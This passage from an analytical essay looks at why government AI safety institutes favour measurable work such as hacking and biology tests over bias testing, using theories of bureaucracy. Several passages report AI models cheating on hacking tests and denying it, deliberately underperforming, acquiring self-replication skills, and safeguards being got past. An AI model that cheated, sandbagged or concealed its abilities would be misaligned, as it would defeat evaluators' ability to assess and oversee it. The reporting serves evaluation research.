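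Both sets of findings could be right. Gilens and colleagues told survey respondents what each governor had done, but real voters hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster, and may never hear about a flood wall. Politicians also seem to misread voters. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative brief on a 2022 study of legislators, reports that legislators typically assume the public cares more about relief than preparedness.

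Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) offers a less hopeful explanation. In their model, voters can't see politicians' motives and would punish an incumbent for spending more on prevention, even though they know the government spends too little on it. One natural reason would be that voters suspect the money serves the politician. Gilens and colleagues found that the risk of misspent funds was not an especially persuasive reason to prefer relief, which is some evidence against that suspicion. For an agency, though, politicians' beliefs about voters matter more than voters' actual opinions, because a minister who believes that prevention wins no votes will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

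### Opponents, rival principals and the founding document

Terry Moe, a political scientist, thought that principals in the United States often don't want an agency to work, contrary to what the accounts above assume. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," he wrote in a 1989 chapter that Wikisum summarises. A group that wants a new agency usually needs some of its opponents' votes to pass the law, and the opponents ask for things that will weaken the agency, such as divided authority or extra rounds of appeal. The supporters also know that they may lose the next election, so they protect the agency from whoever controls it next by writing detailed rules, which also make it slower and clumsier.

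The trucking law of 1980 was such a compromise. Congress eased entry to the market but kept the old requirements that a new firm be fit and meet a public need. Taylor defended both requirements before Congress, and they left the ICC a legal basis for refusing applicants after the law passed.

Principals who disagree can give an agency more freedom. Suppose a president wants an institute to spend 30% of its budget on fraud and Congress wants 70%. If the institute now spends 50%, any law changing that share would displease one of them, so neither can easily get such a law passed. The staff could move to 40% or 60% and still be safe from legislation, but either principal could still act against them alone. At Taylor's confirmation hearing, a senator warned him that the committee, which strongly favoured competition, would be watching "very closely". House and Senate committees then held hearings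 for five years but never established why the number of certificates had fallen. In Britain, ministers usually belong to the party that controls the House of Commons, so disagreements are more likely between departments, for example when the Treasury wants savings and the Home Office wants work on crime.

An institute that a minister or president creates alone avoids the bargaining Moe describes, because its opponents have no part in the design. But it also has no protection from the next minister.

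| | Executive decision | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who shapes the design | The government of the day | The government, its opponents and interest groups |
| How to change the mandate | Another decision | Another law |
| What staff can cite against an unwelcome order | Earlier promises by ministers | Legal duties |
| Likely weakness | A successor can reverse it quickly | Compromises that slow the work |

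Howell and Lewis (2002) found that agencies American presidents create by executive action are less insulated from presidential control than those Congress creates by law. Lewis writes in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that insulation helps an agency survive. AI institutes have been of the less insulated kind. In February 2025 a British minister could change the UK institute's name and stated focus without an act of Parliament, and in 2026 the White House could remove the US institute's director after four days.

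A statute protects an agency only partly, however. Congress set up the ICC as an independent commission and gave presidents no power to dismiss its members, yet Reagan's choice of chairman changed its output within a month. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and had its own founding law, closed in 1995 after Congress stopped funding it. A law that names specific tasks would probably protect an institute's work better than one that only establishes the institute. If an act required annual tests for AI-enabled fraud, a minister who wanted to drop them would have to break the law or get it repealed.

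### Two predictions, and whether they can fail

A principal who thinks mostly about voters is likely to push an AI institute to work on harms whose victims complain, such as fraud and abusive images. One more concerned with national defence is likely to push it to work on attacks that haven't happened yet, since defence and intelligence officials routinely prepare for those.

Healy and Malhotra's spending figures give some support to the prediction about defence. Between the 2000 and 2004 election cycles, federal spending on preparedness for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes fell from $1.59 to $0.53 a person. Meanwhile, the government greatly expanded grants to fire services, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Including those grants, the 2004 figure was $3.55. Spending had shifted from more routine dangers to security, though terrorism was the rarer risk. But this followed the attacks of September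 2001, so it doesn't show that a government would spend as much on a kind of attack that nobody had yet carried out.

Together, the two predictions could explain almost any choice of task if an analyst infers a minister's preferences from the institute's work. The analyst could conclude that the minister cared about defence because the institute studies bioweapons, or about voters because it studies fraud. This reasoning is circular, as are some explanations from culture. To avoid this, an analyst has to establish the principal's preferences from earlier evidence, such as manifestos, speeches and budget requests.

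Even the direction of a change can be hard to predict. Reagan campaigned in 1980 as a deregulator, but he was also endorsed by the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, which strongly opposed deregulation of trucking. In May 1981 a careful analyst could have predicted either that the ICC would issue more certificates or that it would issue fewer. Taylor himself told Congress that he was neither a regulator nor a deregulator. The theory did predict that the number of certificates would change soon after the new chairman arrived. It would have counted against the theory if the number had stayed the same or had started falling months earlier.

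The theory would clearly fail the same test at an AI institute if a new government announced different priorities and appointed its own director, and a year later the same teams were doing the same projects. Smaller changes will be harder to detect than at the ICC, which issued thousands of certificates a month, because an AI institute may publish only a handful of reports and keep some of its findings secret. The most informative cases are those in which the principal and the staff want different things, as they may well do over fraud. If a minister worried about hackers and the institute ran more hacking tests, that would be weak evidence of political control, since the evaluators might have run them anyway.

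## Why agencies favour work whose results can be measured

Waterman and Wood could trace a new chairman's effect on trucking because the ICC issued certificates that anyone could count. Most government work is harder to check, and this can affect what an agency does even when its staff and its minister want the same things. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe operators' work (outputs) and whether they can observe its results (outcomes).

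| Type | Outputs visible? | Outcomes visible? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | A tax service, whose managers can count both the returns that staff process and the money that comes in |
| Procedural | Yes | No | OSHA, whose managers can count inspections but can't easily tell whether workers are healthier |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war, whose generals can't watch every platoon but soon learn who won |
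| Coping | No | No | A school, whose head sees few lessons and can't separate a teacher's influence from a family's |

Managers of a production agency can judge staff by results, though Wilson warned that managers tend to focus on the results that are easiest to count. Managers of a procedural agency can't judge staff this way, so they check whether staff followed the rules. An agency's type can change with its situation. An army, for example, is procedural in peacetime but becomes a craft organisation in wartime.

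An AI institute is closest to a procedural agency. A minister can see that it tested a model and wrote a report, but can't see an attack that the test helped to prevent. The fit is imperfect because ministers can seldom judge how good a test was. Work on fraud would be closer to the production type because banks and the police record losses, although many things besides an institute's work affect those losses.

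### Why quiet years prove little

An institute would prove little by pointing to the years in which no catastrophe happened. A statistical rule of thumb, the rule of three, shows how little. Suppose an event has the same probability p every year, independently of other years. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p compatible with such a record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about 3 and the highest compatible p is about 3/n.

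Thirty years without an attack therefore show only that the annual risk is probably below 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 years. The two main AI institutes have existed for about three years. The approximation is poor for so short a period, but the exact formula gives a limit of 63% a year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk of a mass-casualty attack with AI is that high, but the evidence for a lower figure has to come from sources other than the record of attacks.

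The record is even less informative about whether an institute has helped. If an institute cut the annual risk from 2% to 1%, which would be a great achievement, the chance of ten quiet years would rise from 82% to 90%. Ten quiet years would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the risk was 1% or 2%. This calculation also assumes that the risk is otherwise constant, but AI models change every few months.

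Changes in fraud are much easier to detect. If a country records 10,000 independent cases a month, chance alone will typically move the figure by about 100, so a fall of 500 would soon stand out. A statistician would still have to work out what caused the fall.

### A model of two tasks

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of what this does to people's effort in 1991. A worker has two tasks and chooses how much effort to put into each, t1 and t2. A unit of effort earns a reward of b1 on the first task and b2 on the second. In a government agency the reward might be praise, promotion or a bigger budget. Effort also has a cost, which in a simple version is

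½t1² + ½t2² + γt1t2.

The last term describes how work on one task affects the other. If γ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and work on one makes the other harder, as happens when both need the same few experts. If γ is negative, they are complements, and work on one makes the other easier.

The worker maximises rewards minus cost. A worker who does only the first task will raise t1 until another unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at t1 = b1. At that point the first bit of effort on the second task would earn b2 and cost γb1. So the second task gets effort only if b2 exceeds γb1. With γ = 0.5 and b1 = 1, the threshold is 0.5:

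| Reward for task 2 (b2) | Effort on task 1 (t1) | Effort on task 2 (t2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

This calculation does not include the public value of the second task. At a reward of 0.2, the worker would ignore the task even if it saved a thousand times as many lives as the first.

A principal who knows that a task is valuable might still set its reward, b2, low because the results are hard to measure. A reward based on a poor measure mostly reflects luck, and people who dislike risk want compensation for bearing it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the principal may do better to weaken the reward for the easily measured task too, because otherwise that task draws effort away from the other. They thought this helped explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage.

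In the example, if b2 stays at 0.2 and b1 also falls to 0.2, the worker puts 0.13 into each task. The effort is balanced, but very little work gets done, because the simple version of the model assumes that nobody works without a reward. Holmström and Milgrom also allowed for people who do some work because they like the job. Many researchers at AI institutes are probably like this, since they gave up higher salaries to work there, so a minister might get more balanced work by not asking them for impressive numbers.

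The sign of γ matters a great deal. If it is −0.5 and the rewards are 1 and 0.2, the worker puts 1.47 units of effort into the first task and 0.93 into the second, even though the second task's reward is only a fifth as large. Some of an AI institute's tasks probably complement each other in this way, since hacking tests and biology tests draw on many of the same skills.

Biber uses this model to explain why agencies neglect some of the goals that Congress gives them, and points out that this can happen even when an agency wants exactly what the legislature wants. As long as the legislature isn't sure that the agency shares its goals, it will monitor and reward what it can measure, which gives the agency a reason to favour measurable work. Unlike theories in which officials and politicians want different things, the model therefore explains neglect in cases where the staff are sincere and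 nobody has captured the agency.

Governments have only blunt ways to reward results. Civil service pay depends little on them, and hearings and budget cuts take up politicians' time. But officials also care about their next job, and Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole modelled how this affects agencies in 1999. In their model, future employers judge an official's ability from past performance. If the official works on many tasks, each result says less about ability, so the official gains less from working hard. An unclear mission weakens the incentive further because outsiders don't know which results to judge.

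Biber explains that agencies can respond by narrowing their mission and hiring professionals trained for it. Their work is then easier to evaluate, but the agency has in effect dropped some of its goals. This may well apply to AI institutes, since many of their researchers will go back to AI companies. Any of those companies would understand what a researcher achieved by finding a way past a leading model's safeguards, but they would find it harder to assess two years of work with a housing regulator on discriminatory algorithms.

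### Owls, timber and performance scores

Biber's main example is the Forest Service, whose logging continued long after Congress told it to pursue other goals as well. One explanation is that its staff were trained in forestry. Another is that timber is easy to measure, so a manager can put a quantity in a plan and check it at the end of the year. The service set timber quotas and judged field staff partly by whether they met them. Until 2000 its planning rules required a specific figure for timber sales but, for native animals, required only that plans "maintain viable populations".

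Some of the other goals were hard to measure. A researcher in the mid-1980s estimated that tracking yearly changes in a single bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. For other goals, people couldn't agree on what to count. Estimates of how much federal land in Utah had the qualities of wilderness ranged from 3.4 million acres to over 9 million, depending on whether a government agency or environmentalists did the survey.

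However, the service could have measured more than it did. In the 1970s, biologists began to worry that logging in the Pacific Northwest was harming the spotted owl, which lives in old forests, but the service was slow to collect data on the owl. According to one history that Biber cites, officials preferred not to know more because the findings might interfere with logging. Later they gave the lack of data as a reason not to change their plans. Congress's auditors reported in 1991 that the service regularly failed to do the wildlife monitoring it had promised. A goal can therefore be hard to measure because an agency chose not to measure it, in which case the difficulty of measuring it can't be the original reason the agency neglected it.

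Biber admits that the case has too many causes to separate neatly. Besides the political pressure for timber, the service had a financial motive to sell it, because the service kept some of the proceeds.

Lee's *Beyond Agency Core Mission* describes an agency's core mission as a filter for the assignments it receives, and warns that this filter can leave dangerous gaps in regulation. But one of Lee's examples suggests that mission doesn't fully explain which assignments an agency takes seriously. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has vigorously enforced a law against bribing foreign officials, though most people think of its mission as protecting investors. Measurability may help explain this, since bribery prosecutions produce cases and fines that the commission can count.

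Biber also writes that a legislature can respond to a neglected goal by taking the decision back, splitting the agency, making it develop better measures, or bringing in another agency. The second agency may only have a right to comment, or it may be able to block decisions, as the Fish and Wildlife Service can under the Endangered Species Act when a project threatens a species. Stronger powers are more likely to protect the neglected goal, but they also cause more delay and lawsuits. In Britain, a mild version would be for the equality regulator to comment each year on the AI institute's testing plans. This would cost little, but the institute could ignore the comments.

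Forest Service stories share a közös problem with other case studies, because scholars tend to pick agencies that went wrong. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, looked at nearly the whole federal government instead. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office rated about a thousand federal programmes, partly on how far they had achieved their goals. Carrigan averaged these scores for results, which ran from 0 to 100, for each of 144 agencies, giving larger programmes more weight. He compared the 38 agencies that both regulated and had some other function, such as collecting revenue, with the other 106.

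The combined agencies averaged 47.90 and the others 56.94. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for agencies' funding and political leanings, and about the same when he compared agencies within the same department. So agencies with mixed purposes seem to perform worse, as Biber's theory would suggest.

The details fit the theory less well. If one function had crowded out the other, the favoured function should have scored higher, but within the 38 agencies the regulatory programmes averaged 49.00 and the rest 48.23, which is about equally poor. Agencies that mixed several kinds of non-regulatory work also did not generally do worse than others. Dewatripont and his colleagues would expect unclear missions to be part of the problem, and there is some sign of this. In the combined agencies, 29% of staff strongly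 agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. But this difference explained only part of the gap in performance.

Carrigan's results count against a simple version of the theory in which an agency's second function always suffers. They are weaker evidence about hard-to-measure goals, because regulation isn't always the harder function to measure, and because the budget office scored programmes against written goals. A goal that nobody had found a way to measure might be missing from the data. The scores, given by President George W. Bush's budget office, also favoured agencies with a conservative reputation. A difference of two standard deviations in reputation corresponded to a difference of about 11 points, more than the gap Carrigan was studying.

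His case study also shows that splitting an agency can make its functions harder to coordinate. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the government divided the Minerals Management Service, which had regulated offshore drilling, promoted it and collected revenue from it. The government had originally combined these functions because two earlier agencies had failed to coordinate them. Carrigan thought the service favoured drilling over safety much more because of political pressure and public opinion than because of internal confusion.

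### How tests make rare risks countable

AI institutes can get measurable results from work on catastrophic risks because they mostly measure what models can do. Evaluators can test a model's ability to help someone cause a catastrophe as often as they like, without a catastrophe ever happening. If institutes measured outcomes instead, they would be expected to prefer work on frequent harms, which leave victims and losses to count.

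The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) contains many such measurements, drawn from two years of tests on more than 30 models. In hacking, the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and half of them two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which normally requires more than ten years' experience. The length of task that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and the pace has since increased.

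The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended exam questions in each of biology and chemistry. People with PhDs scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and models exceeded both scores during 2024. In another test, models write a protocol, a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, which is scored out of ten for whether it could work. The institute tried some of these protocols in a laboratory. It also compared protocols for recovering a virus written by people without scientific training. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (the 95% range was 2.8 to 7.9).

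The institute uses numbers to track even loss of control. Its RepliBench test assesses whether a model could copy itself across the internet, using tasks such as passing a bank's identity checks or renting computing power. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025. The institute also measures the strength of safeguards by how long an expert needs to get past them. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to find a general way past the biology safeguards rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

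DualChem, the US institute's chemistry test with Scale AI, does much the same for chemical weapons. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's 600 questions are ones a legitimate chemist might ask, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could make a useful or a dangerous material. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the danger was high and the benefit low, but told FedScoop they found no such pattern.

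Testing 30 models on 600 questions each produces 18,000 answers to mark. There have been no mass-casualty chemical attacks with AI help, and by the rule of three it would take centuries without an attack to learn much about how likely one is. A test like DualChem therefore removes much of the disadvantage that a rare risk would otherwise have when agencies favour work with measurable results.

Ministers can use these numbers. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, praised the institute for "putting hard numbers" behind a speculative debate. A government factsheet from the same month, *AI Security Institute* (2025), said the work gave the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. In the two-task model, b1 is high for work that produces a graph.

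But the wish for publicity probably didn't determine which tests the AI Security Institute built. For its first two years, it shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Officials may still have liked the numbers in private.

### Which risks have a usable test

Cyber capability is probably the easiest of the main risks to test. An evaluator hides a short piece of text on a computer, and the model either finds it or doesn't. A program can check the answer, so the evaluator can repeat the test on every new model with little extra work.

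| Risk | Can anyone count the harm itself? | What a test can score | Main weakness of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Partly, with access to records of decisions | Differences in how a model treats groups | People disagree about which differences are unfair |
| Cyber capability | Partly, since many victims stay silent | Whether the model completed an attack | Test networks may be easier than real ones |
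| Biological assistance | No known mass-casualty attack | Exam answers, protocols, novices' success in a laboratory | Nobody can safely test a whole attack |
| Loss of control | Only small incidents so far | Separate skills, such as renting a computer | A model that can do something may never try to, or may hide that it can |

Bias offers plenty to measure, but the measures can conflict. Suppose a program predicts which defendants will reoffend. In one group, 50 of 100 people would reoffend, and in another, 20 of 100 would. The program flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags would reoffend, and it catches 80% of those who would, so it looks fair. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). When groups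 reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can make all three percentages equal across them. Someone has to decide which matters most, as someone had to decide what counted as wilderness in Utah. An institute of technical experts has reason to avoid that decision, especially if its minister would dislike the answer.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains no measure of bias. Its short section on society covers only effects closely tied to what models can do, which the AI Security Institute contrasts with more diffuse economic and environmental effects.

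The theory therefore predicts that AI institutes will favour risks they have a usable test for, whether the harm is frequent or rare. It predicts a lot of work on hacking, and on biology and chemistry too, at least while governments will pay for laboratories and experts. It predicts little work on bias, even though bias is frequent. On loss of control, institutes should work more on the parts that evaluators can turn into tasks, such as self-copying, than on whether a model would try to escape, which is harder to score. The prediction for fraud is less clear, because losses are easy to count but nobody has an agreed test for how much a given model adds to them.

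One difficulty with this prediction is that "usable" is vague. Researchers had already published tests of bias before the institutes existed, including BBQ, a set of questions from 2021 that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes. BBQ is cheap to run and produces a score. It measures a model's answers to artificial questions rather than anyone's chances of a loan, but a chemistry exam has the same kind of limitation. If an institute ignores a cheap test of bias and spends heavily on an expensive one for biology, something other than measurability must be influencing its choice, perhaps the interests of its staff or the minister.

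Second, institutes build many of the tests themselves. The American government chose chemistry before DualChem existed, so the test can't have caused the choice. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build a test in any area the government cares about. If he is right, a missing test for some risk may show only that nobody has asked for one, as with the owls. Measurability would then do more to keep an institute working on a subject than to get it started, because once a test exists it takes little work to run it on the next model. This could be checked when a good test appears for a risk that an institute has neglected. If measurability matters in its own right, the institute should start working on that risk even with the same staff and minister.

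### Whether the scores track the danger

An institute may be measuring the wrong thing very precisely. In 2025 the AI Security Institute acknowledged that success in a controlled test may not carry over to the real world, and that RepliBench uses simplified versions of what a model would really have to do. In late 2025, models that did well on separate hacking tasks still struggled to carry out a long attack on a test network. They could often complete the first of nine stages, but seldom the second or third.

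That gap narrowed quickly. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Models that improved on the simpler tests later improved on this harder one, which is modest evidence that the simpler tests measured a real capability. The biology results have some similar support. In the institute's own studies, novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed.

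Scores can also be too low. In one experiment, the institute spent two weeks improving the software tools and instructions it gave a model for hacking. The model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model itself. A determined attacker might do the same work and achieve a higher success rate than the official score.

Test scores can also be too high. In July 2026 the UK institute reported testing five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that gets the hidden text by a trick hasn't shown the skill the task was supposed to measure, though its willingness to cheat is worth knowing about. Models can also do well because they have seen the questions in training, which is why Scale keeps DualChem's questions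 private.

The problem is worst for loss of control, where the model being tested might have a reason to mislead the tester. Models can deliberately underperform when told to, and the institute found this harder to detect on more complex tasks. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model had deliberately underperformed without being told to. It found none, but warned that its methods could have missed some. More recently, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening.

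Timing is another limit. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that some risks now appear while a company is still developing a model. A test just before release would come too late for those risks.

None of this refutes the prediction about where institutes put their effort, because a number can attract effort whether or not it is a good guide to danger. It does suggest that the same effect may appear in how institutes divide their time between running tests and checking that they are valid. Checking a test takes a lot of work, and few people outside the institute can judge whether it has been done well. Running the same test on another model gives a minister a new result within days. The two-task model applies here as much as to the choice between bioweapons and bias, and it implies that an institute under pressure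 for results will test more models and spend less time checking its tests. The UK institute's laboratory trials and its study of cheating are evidence that it has resisted this so far.

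## Supporters, opponents and rival agencies

An institute might ignore a cheap test of bias because bias tests make enemies. Measurability can't explain that choice. An agency needs outsiders who will defend its budget, and it is safer if no powerful group wants it closed. Its head therefore has to consider whom a new task will please or anger.

### Who gains and who pays

Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits, and separately their costs, fall on a few people or are spread over many. A small group with a lot at stake has good reason to organise, while someone who stands to gain or lose a few pounds usually doesn't bother.

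| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: both sides organise, as unions and employers do over workplace safety | Client politics: only the beneficiaries organise, as with a tax loophole for one industry |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: only the opponents organise, as when a politician tries to close that loophole | Majoritarian politics: neither side organises much, as with state pensions |

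The example of a tax loophole comes from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, and the example of closing one comes from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*. Both are teaching materials. The same tax break can be easy to create and hard to abolish because the people who gain from it are organised in both cases.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* criticises Wilson's version of the grid, arguing that politics partly determines who gains and who loses. It replaces his categories with a simpler test of whether each side is organised. For example, about 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured stronger background checks on gun-show buyers, but Congress repeatedly rejected the proposal, which the National Rifle Association opposed.

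Wilson wrote long before there were AI institutes, so placing their tasks in his grid takes some guesswork.

| Task | Who gains | Who pays | Likely politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias testing | Groups that face discrimination | AI companies, and the banks and employers that use their models | Interest-group |
| Fraud | Banks and people whom criminals target | Mostly taxpayers | Client |
| Cyber misuse | Security agencies and companies with networks to protect | Mostly taxpayers | Client |
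| Rare catastrophic risk | Nearly everyone | Taxpayers, or AI companies if a test delays a release | Majoritarian, or entrepreneurial if a release is at stake |

Fraud and cyber misuse are the politically easiest tasks for an institute because criminals don't organise to lobby against them. Bias testing has both organised supporters and organised opponents, but the people who benefit from it are less well organised than a trade union because many victims of a biased algorithm never find out about the bias.

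These placements depend on what a government does with the results. Testing whether a model can help with pathogens costs taxpayers a little, but if the result delays a release, a few rich companies lose a great deal and have a strong reason to oppose it. Work on fraud would also become more contentious if ministers made AI companies repay the victims. An institute that could block a model would probably meet much more opposition than one without powers, even if both ran the same tests.

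### Why future victims can't organise

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* argues that a group can have political influence only if it understands its interests, turns them into a programme, acts together, and rewards or punishes politicians. It gives the future victims of gun violence as an example of a group that can't do this, because they don't yet know who they are. The future victims of an engineered virus don't know who they are either.

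Everyone is at some risk, but few people will campaign for protection. Suppose a testing programme cuts each person's chance of dying in an attack by one in a million a year. In a country of 70 million people, that would save about 70 lives a year on average. But hardly anyone will go to a meeting for such a small reduction in their own risk, especially since they would get the same protection if they stayed at home. A bank that loses £50 million a year to voice-cloning scams, by contrast, can easily justify hiring a lobbyist.

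Somebody else therefore has to speak for the future victims. Wilson assigns this role to policy entrepreneurs, such as Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s. For AI catastrophes, the candidates include research groups, the institutes' own staff, and security agencies. They also have their own interests. An intelligence agency, for example, is likely to care more about what a hostile state might do with a model than about an accident at an American company.

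Politicians may also act for an unorganised public if they expect angry voters to blame them later. That expectation has probably grown since 2023. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described growing public anxiety in November about AI agents escaping control.

### Why an agency head might turn down money

Wilson thought agency heads usually care more about autonomy than about a larger budget. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, draws on Wilson to define autonomy as undisputed jurisdiction over a policy area, with few rival agencies and few political constraints. A bigger budget can reduce autonomy if it comes with another committee to answer to or another agency that wants the same work. davekasten mentions one of Wilson's examples, in which the American armed services accepted lower budgets in exchange for less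 oversight by the Pentagon.

The FBI refused drug work partly because drug trafficking is difficult to solve, but Ellison also mentions J. Edgar Hoover's fear that undercover agents would mix with criminals and become corrupt. The bureau could have lost much of its freedom after a scandal.

Wilson offered agency heads six practical rules for protecting their turf. The right-hand column applies them to an AI institute.

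| Wilson's advice, in paraphrase | What it might mean for an AI institute |
|---|---|
| Look for tasks that nobody else performs | Test models before their release |
| Fight organisations that try to take over your tasks | Resist a second government testing body |
| Avoid tasks far from your central mission | Leave consumer complaints to others |
| Be wary of joint ventures | Keep control of tests run with an intelligence agency |
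| Avoid tasks that produce divided or hostile constituencies | Drop work on bias |
| Avoid vulnerabilities you have learned about the hard way | Stay away from a subject that once caused a scandal |

In *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, Ting (2002) finds gaps in the reasons Wilson gives for agencies to refuse work. An agency can't easily tell in advance which tasks fit its mission. It has little reason to refuse a task because of the cost if the legislature pays in full, or because it might fail if nobody would punish it for failing. The objection about punishment is fair in general but weaker for AI institutes, because a minister or president can remove an institute's director quickly.

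Herrera, Reuben and Ting (2016), in *Turf Wars*, modelled when an agency will share a project. The agency cares about the project's total output and also about a prize, such as public credit, that goes to whichever partner seems to have contributed more. Suppose an AI institute would produce 0.5 units of useful work and an intelligence agency 0.9. In the model, the institute's chance of winning the credit if it shares is (0.5 − 0.9 + 1)/2, or 30%. Let each unit of output be worth 1 to the institute for its own sake and β to whoever gets the credit. If both would work hard, the institute's effort costs the same whether or not it shares, so only the rest matters:

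- sharing is worth 1.4 + 0.3 × 1.4β, or 1.4 + 0.42β
- keeping the project is worth 0.5 + 0.5β

The institute keeps the project when 0.08β exceeds 0.9, that is, when β is above 11.25. Total output then falls from 1.4 to 0.5. Herrera and colleagues found the same pattern in a laboratory experiment. A larger prize made people work harder, but a very large one led some to exclude a useful partner.

Staff who mostly want a dangerous model caught should therefore be willing to share with other agencies. A minister could make them less willing by heavily praising whichever agency finds the danger.

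Joint work can also protect an agency. Napolio (2023), in *Executive coalition building*, argues that agencies form coalitions partly to convince their overseers that a policy is efficient and worth keeping. For a young institute with no statute, this seems a better guide than Wilson's fourth rule. The UK institute's partnership with the Home Office gives a powerful department a reason to want the institute to survive, though that department will naturally want work on crime in return. Joint work also carries some risk, because a security agency that learns to run the tests itself may stop needing the institute.

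### Why an institute might drop bias testing

The clearest prediction, from the rule about hostile constituencies, is that an institute will drop contested work on bias even if measuring bias takes few resources. In February 2025 the UK government said that its institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. It makes sense that the government named these subjects together, because if officials report that a model is unfair to a minority, campaigners against discrimination will want the company to correct it, while others will suspect the government of dictating what the model may say.

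A better test doesn't resolve this disagreement, and may just give both sides a more precise number to argue about. Since easy-to-run tests for bias such as BBQ already existed, the theory about measurable work predicts that the institute would have kept working on bias. The British decision to drop it fits the rule about constituencies better.

In the same announcement, the government kept work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also frequent harms, so frequency can't explain why it dropped work on bias. One obvious difference is that fraud has no respectable defenders.

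This choice may not be evidence for Wilson's rule, because fraud and child abuse are also crimes, and a government that simply wanted an institute for security and crime would have made the same choice. Wilson also wrote the rule for agency heads, but here a minister announced the decision. Ministers dislike making enemies too, so the theory may be right about the motive but wrong about who had it. Disinformation from a hostile state would be a better test, because a government can call it a security risk, but any work on it leads to arguments about free speech. If Wilson's rule is right, an institute would avoid that subject too, or study it in a way that doesn't require judging anyone's political opinions.

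A legislature that wanted both kinds of work could also give the institute a reason to do both. In Ting's model, when an agency would choose to do less of every task than the legislature wants, the legislature can gain by giving it all the tasks and reserving the largest reward for success on all of them. The common advice is instead to move a neglected task to its own agency. Ting's approach works only if the legislature can tell whether the bias work succeeded, and people disagree about what would count as success.

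The institutes' supporters have also disagreed about loss of control. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) urged Congress to make the US institute permanent and recommended that it test for biological, chemical and cyber risks, but dismissed the fear of AI escaping human control as speculative and distracting. In March 2025, a director who talked a lot about loss of control could have alienated such supporters. That risk is probably lower after the incidents of 2026.

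### Whether support became protection

The British decision drew immediate complaints. The Independent quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, as saying it was unclear whether anyone else in government would take over the work on bias. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change another downgrade of ethics in AI development.

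Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of AI companies, focused on the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She welcomed the possibility of the UK institute examining military uses of AI, but warned that superficial checks could give unsafe systems official approval. She wanted evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry.

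The critics had no single demand. They could embarrass a minister for a day or two, but they had no large membership that might vote against him, and the government went ahead despite their criticism.

The US institute nominally had more supporters. Its consortium, founded in February 2024, had more than 280 members, including companies, universities and advocacy groups. Brookings wanted the institute's experts to be well paid and protected by statute, and some members of Congress had proposed such a statute. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to ABC News.

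This did not protect the institute very well. In November 2026 ABC News reported that its budget was $10 million a year, the same as two years earlier and about an eighth of the British figure. The White House had removed one director within days, his replacement had resigned within months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The institute had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

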